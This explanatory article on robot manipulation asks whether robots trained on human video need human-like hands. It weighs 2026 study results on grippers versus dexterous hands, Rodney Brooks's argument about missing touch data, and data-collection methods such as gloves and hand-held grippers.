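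The best results came from pretraining on both video and a small set of matched recordings, in which people and the robot did 344 similar tasks in front of the same cameras. The set held about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of the robot. After both kinds of pretraining, and with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the robot folded shirts in 88 percent of attempts and unscrewed water bottles in 55 percent. Models without either the video or the matched recordings failed.

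In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) also found that eight hours of varied recordings from many places did little for their robots until they added about two hours of people doing the task in the robot's own setting. Too much human data can also make a policy worse. In *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Pei (2026) describes an experiment in which a policy trained on five parts human data to one part robot data did worse than one trained on two parts to one.

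### Does the hand have to be human?

Nobody seems to have published the test that would settle this. It would fit the same arm and cameras with a gripper and then a five-fingered hand, and train each with and without the same human recordings. The versions without recordings are needed to measure the gain from human data, which could be larger for the hand even if the gripper still worked better. If human video raised a gripper's success rate from 50 to 70 percent and a hand's from 30 to 60, the hand would have gained more, but a buyer should still choose the gripper.

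LiberAI comes closest. Pei reports the company's finding that a more human-like robot benefits more from the same human data. But LiberAI's robot also has a movable waist and three-jointed wrists, so it can bend and twist as the person wearing the glove did. Some of the advantage may come from the waist and wrists rather than the fingers. The company makes both the robot and the glove.

Punamiya and colleagues used the same human dataset with two gripper robots and one humanoid with five-fingered hands. Adding it improved scores by up to 30 percent on most tasks for all three. The exception was loading a grocery bag, where one gripper robot got worse, even though its arms hang from a frame built to reach as a person does and the other gripper robot's arms stand upright. The researchers suspect that the physical limits of the robot that got worse forced its operators to load the bag differently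 from the people in the recordings. A roughly human layout evidently does not guarantee that a robot can do a task the way people do.

*H2R-Bench* (Rong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators, not physical robots. Eleven generators redrew the same 120 clips of people with a robot doing the task, in one version with a dexterous hand and in another with a gripper. Nine scored higher with the hand, and the best generator scored 84.6 out of 100 with the hand and 77.3 with the gripper. Most of that gap came from whether the generator drew the right kind of robot. The task itself came out almost equally well, so the result may only mean that a human hand is easier to repaint as a mechanical hand than as a gripper.

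There is more evidence on hands of different designs, most of it from simulation. Two studies favour human likeness. *V2P-Manip* (2026) trained four hands from human video, and the one modelled most closely on human proportions succeeded most often, at 82.4 percent, compared with 52 percent for the worst. In *Morphometric Imitation* (2026), a 22-joint hand with five fingers was again the best. But finger size seems to matter as well as finger count. A three-fingered hand beat the Allegro, a bulky research hand with more fingers, because its slimmer fingers fitted close to the table and into narrow objects.

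Other results show much less difference. In *GRASP* (2026), a program searched for movements that would make an object follow the path it took in a human recording. Across 1,352 two-handed tasks, hands with 12 joints succeeded 95.0 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for hands with 20 joints and 94.2 percent for hands with 22.

Practice may explain the disagreement. In *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting* (2026), four robot hands first replayed retargeted human movements exactly. They succeeded 17.1 percent of the time on average, ranging from 0.5 percent for one hand to 50 percent for the Allegro. The researchers then trained a second policy to correct the movements by trial and error, and all four hands reached success rates between 76.5 and 82.5 percent. The choice of hand mattered much less after this training.

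A more basic limit for grippers is how far they open. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that a gripper can't copy a person's grasp of a wide jar if it doesn't open far enough. When Zheng and colleagues removed the finger movements from their training data and kept only the wrist movements, the robot held tools too weakly or closed its hand too early, especially with the tongs and cards. A gripper can use little more than the wrist movements, so it would probably learn less from the same video on tasks like these.

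Their result with three-fingered hands points the other way. A Unitree G1 with seven-joint hands improved by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks after pretraining on human video, though the researchers also needed some recordings from the G1. The wheeled robot kept its base still throughout, and a separate controller kept the G1 standing. The data argument supports human-like arms, hands and camera positions, but these experiments provide no evidence that it extends to walking.

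### What video leaves out

Brooks thinks Figure and Tesla are collecting the wrong data. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long. Video of the first attempt would show how her fingers moved but not what she felt.

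A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure, some to stretching, and some to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. People judge an object's material by eye, predict how hard to grip it, and adjust within moments if they were wrong.

Companies hope that enough data will make up for all this, because learning from raw data has worked so well elsewhere. Brooks replies that the data was never raw. He takes three famous successes and looks at what engineers did before the learning began:

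- Speech recognition starts by cutting sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splitting each one into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs.
- Image recognition starts by arranging the camera's stream of numbers in a grid, so that neighbouring points stay neighbours. Its early layers look for the same small patterns everywhere in the picture, an idea that came from studies of the brains of cats and monkeys.
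- Language models start with text that a program has divided into common pieces of words. A separate round of learning then gives each piece a position among the others according to how people use it.

In each case, people had already spent decades or centuries learning to record and send speech, pictures or words in a way that kept what human senses need. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store or play back touch, and Brooks calls it "probably dumb" to try to teach dexterity without one.

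He also questions what the robots are learning. A policy reacts to sensor readings at each moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Someone tightening a screw intends to turn it until it is tight, and feels when that happens. Models such as π0.7 divide a task into steps, but they decide when to move to the next step mainly from camera images.

The argument about engineered front ends is much weaker than the one about missing information. Many newer image models drop the built-in pattern detectors and learn most of that structure from data, although they still begin with a grid. But however much video a network trains on, it can't learn a force that the video doesn't show, such as the firmer grip that a wet glass needs.

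### Gloves, practice and robots without touch

One reply is to record touch as well. Brooks himself praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a robot hand sits about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand and copies its movements. The robot's fingers have touch sensors, and the wearer feels forces through the joints. *DEX-Mouse* (2026) describes a cheaper portable controller with force feedback. Eight people used it to place objects, push pegs into holes and hammer, and succeeded in 87 percent of attempts. It also controlled hands with four and five fingers without separate calibration.

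Robot hands still have few touch sensors. Pei describes the MIDAS hand, which costs less than $3,000 in parts and has 283 sensors, about a sixtieth of the number of receptors in a human hand, though one sensor and one receptor are not equivalent. Pei also finds little evidence that a model trained with one kind of touch sensor works with another. Video is easy to pool because cameras from different makers produce similar pictures, but touch recordings are mostly usable only with the hardware that made them. Brooks similarly complains that touch has no common format.

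Some of the best results credited to gloves don't depend on touch. LiberAI's glove records movement and first-person images. Under the same further training, 10,000 hours of its data produced better results than 2 million hours of internet video, presumably because the glove measures finger positions that can only be estimated from video. 凤凰网's *清华00后博士，发世界模型，真机成绩远超GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that a model trained on glove data and a quarter of the robot data also beat one trained on all the robot data without glove data. Better measurement of movement clearly helps, but that doesn't refute Brooks's claim that touch matters even when finger positions are accurate.

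Robots can also discover the right forces by practising. In *Dex-One2Many* (2026), researchers gave a simulated hand one human demonstration and let it improve by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. Four different hands had average success rates between 94.6 and 96.8 percent, and they used different grasps to reach the goal the human had shown. This supports learning from people but weakens the case for the human shape, because a hand that works out its own grasp has less need to resemble ours.

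However, simulators model contact poorly, so a hand may practise with the wrong physics. The corrected hands that did well at grasping and lifting were less reliable at harder tasks. In ten attempts at each task, the robot stacked paper cups seven times, poured water six times and turned a bottle within its hand three times.

Brooks's claim that visual data "alone can't possibly be enough" looks too strong, because robots can already do some delicate tasks without touch. Zheng and colleagues' policy used camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and it could sometimes separate a card from a deck or work a syringe. Two of the cameras sat on the wrists and faced the palms, where they could capture a card bending or a cap turning. But the policy's average score was 0.71, with credit for partial success, which is far below what a factory or hospital would accept.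 Liber-0 also did worse on more complicated work. With no demonstrations of the test tasks, it succeeded in 63.5 percent of attempts at picking things up and placing them, and in 10.5 percent of attempts at tasks with several more complex steps.

The numbed woman also lit her match in the end. Taking four times as long might be tolerable for a household robot whose owner is out, if the dropped matches do no harm, but it would be much less so on an assembly line. Unlike a robot trained on video, she had learned to light matches with working fingertips and could still feel the rest of her hand.

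The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) recommends roughly that robots learn the purpose of a task, the choice of grasp and the order of contacts from recordings of people, and the exact movements and forces from robot data. This division seems reasonable. Of the things people's recordings can teach, only the choice of grasp depends much on the robot having a similar hand.

### Grippers that people hold

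Engineers can have people demonstrate tasks with a robot's gripper instead of giving the robot a human hand. The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) is a two-fingered gripper that tracks its own movement while a person holds it and does a task. The recorded movements are already those of a gripper, so nobody has to convert them from the movements of a hand. If the robot has the same gripper, its wrist camera records nearly the same view as the camera on the hand-held device.

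Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come from devices of this kind and are nearly five times the amount of first-person video in Zheng and colleagues' study. Two-fingered grippers are by far the most common robot hands, so this data could be useful for many arms that look nothing like people. Domae and colleagues point out that somebody still has to make the target robot reproduce the recorded movement with steady contact.

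*LaST-HD* (2026) compared three ways of recording human demonstrations, using the same training recipe with 60 demonstrations from each method and some robot data. The success rate was 73 percent with glove recordings, 65 percent with hand-held grippers and 63 percent with video of bare hands. Recording 60 demonstrations by hand took as long as recording 12 on the robot, and training on those 12 robot demonstrations alone gave a success rate 13 points lower than the glove recordings did. All three methods therefore saved time, and the hand-held gripper did about as well as video of bare hands.

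The main disadvantage of a hand-held gripper is that people can't work normally while holding one, as Kareer and colleagues note. A cook can wear a camera through an entire shift, but few would agree to chop onions with a gripper. Companies will therefore probably have to pay people for every hour of gripper data, while video of ordinary work could become almost free. If video from millions of workers turns out to teach robots finger skills that grippers can't copy, human-like hands will have an advantage. But for jobs that a two-jawed gripper can do, a company can already collect plenty of human data for a robot with no human features.
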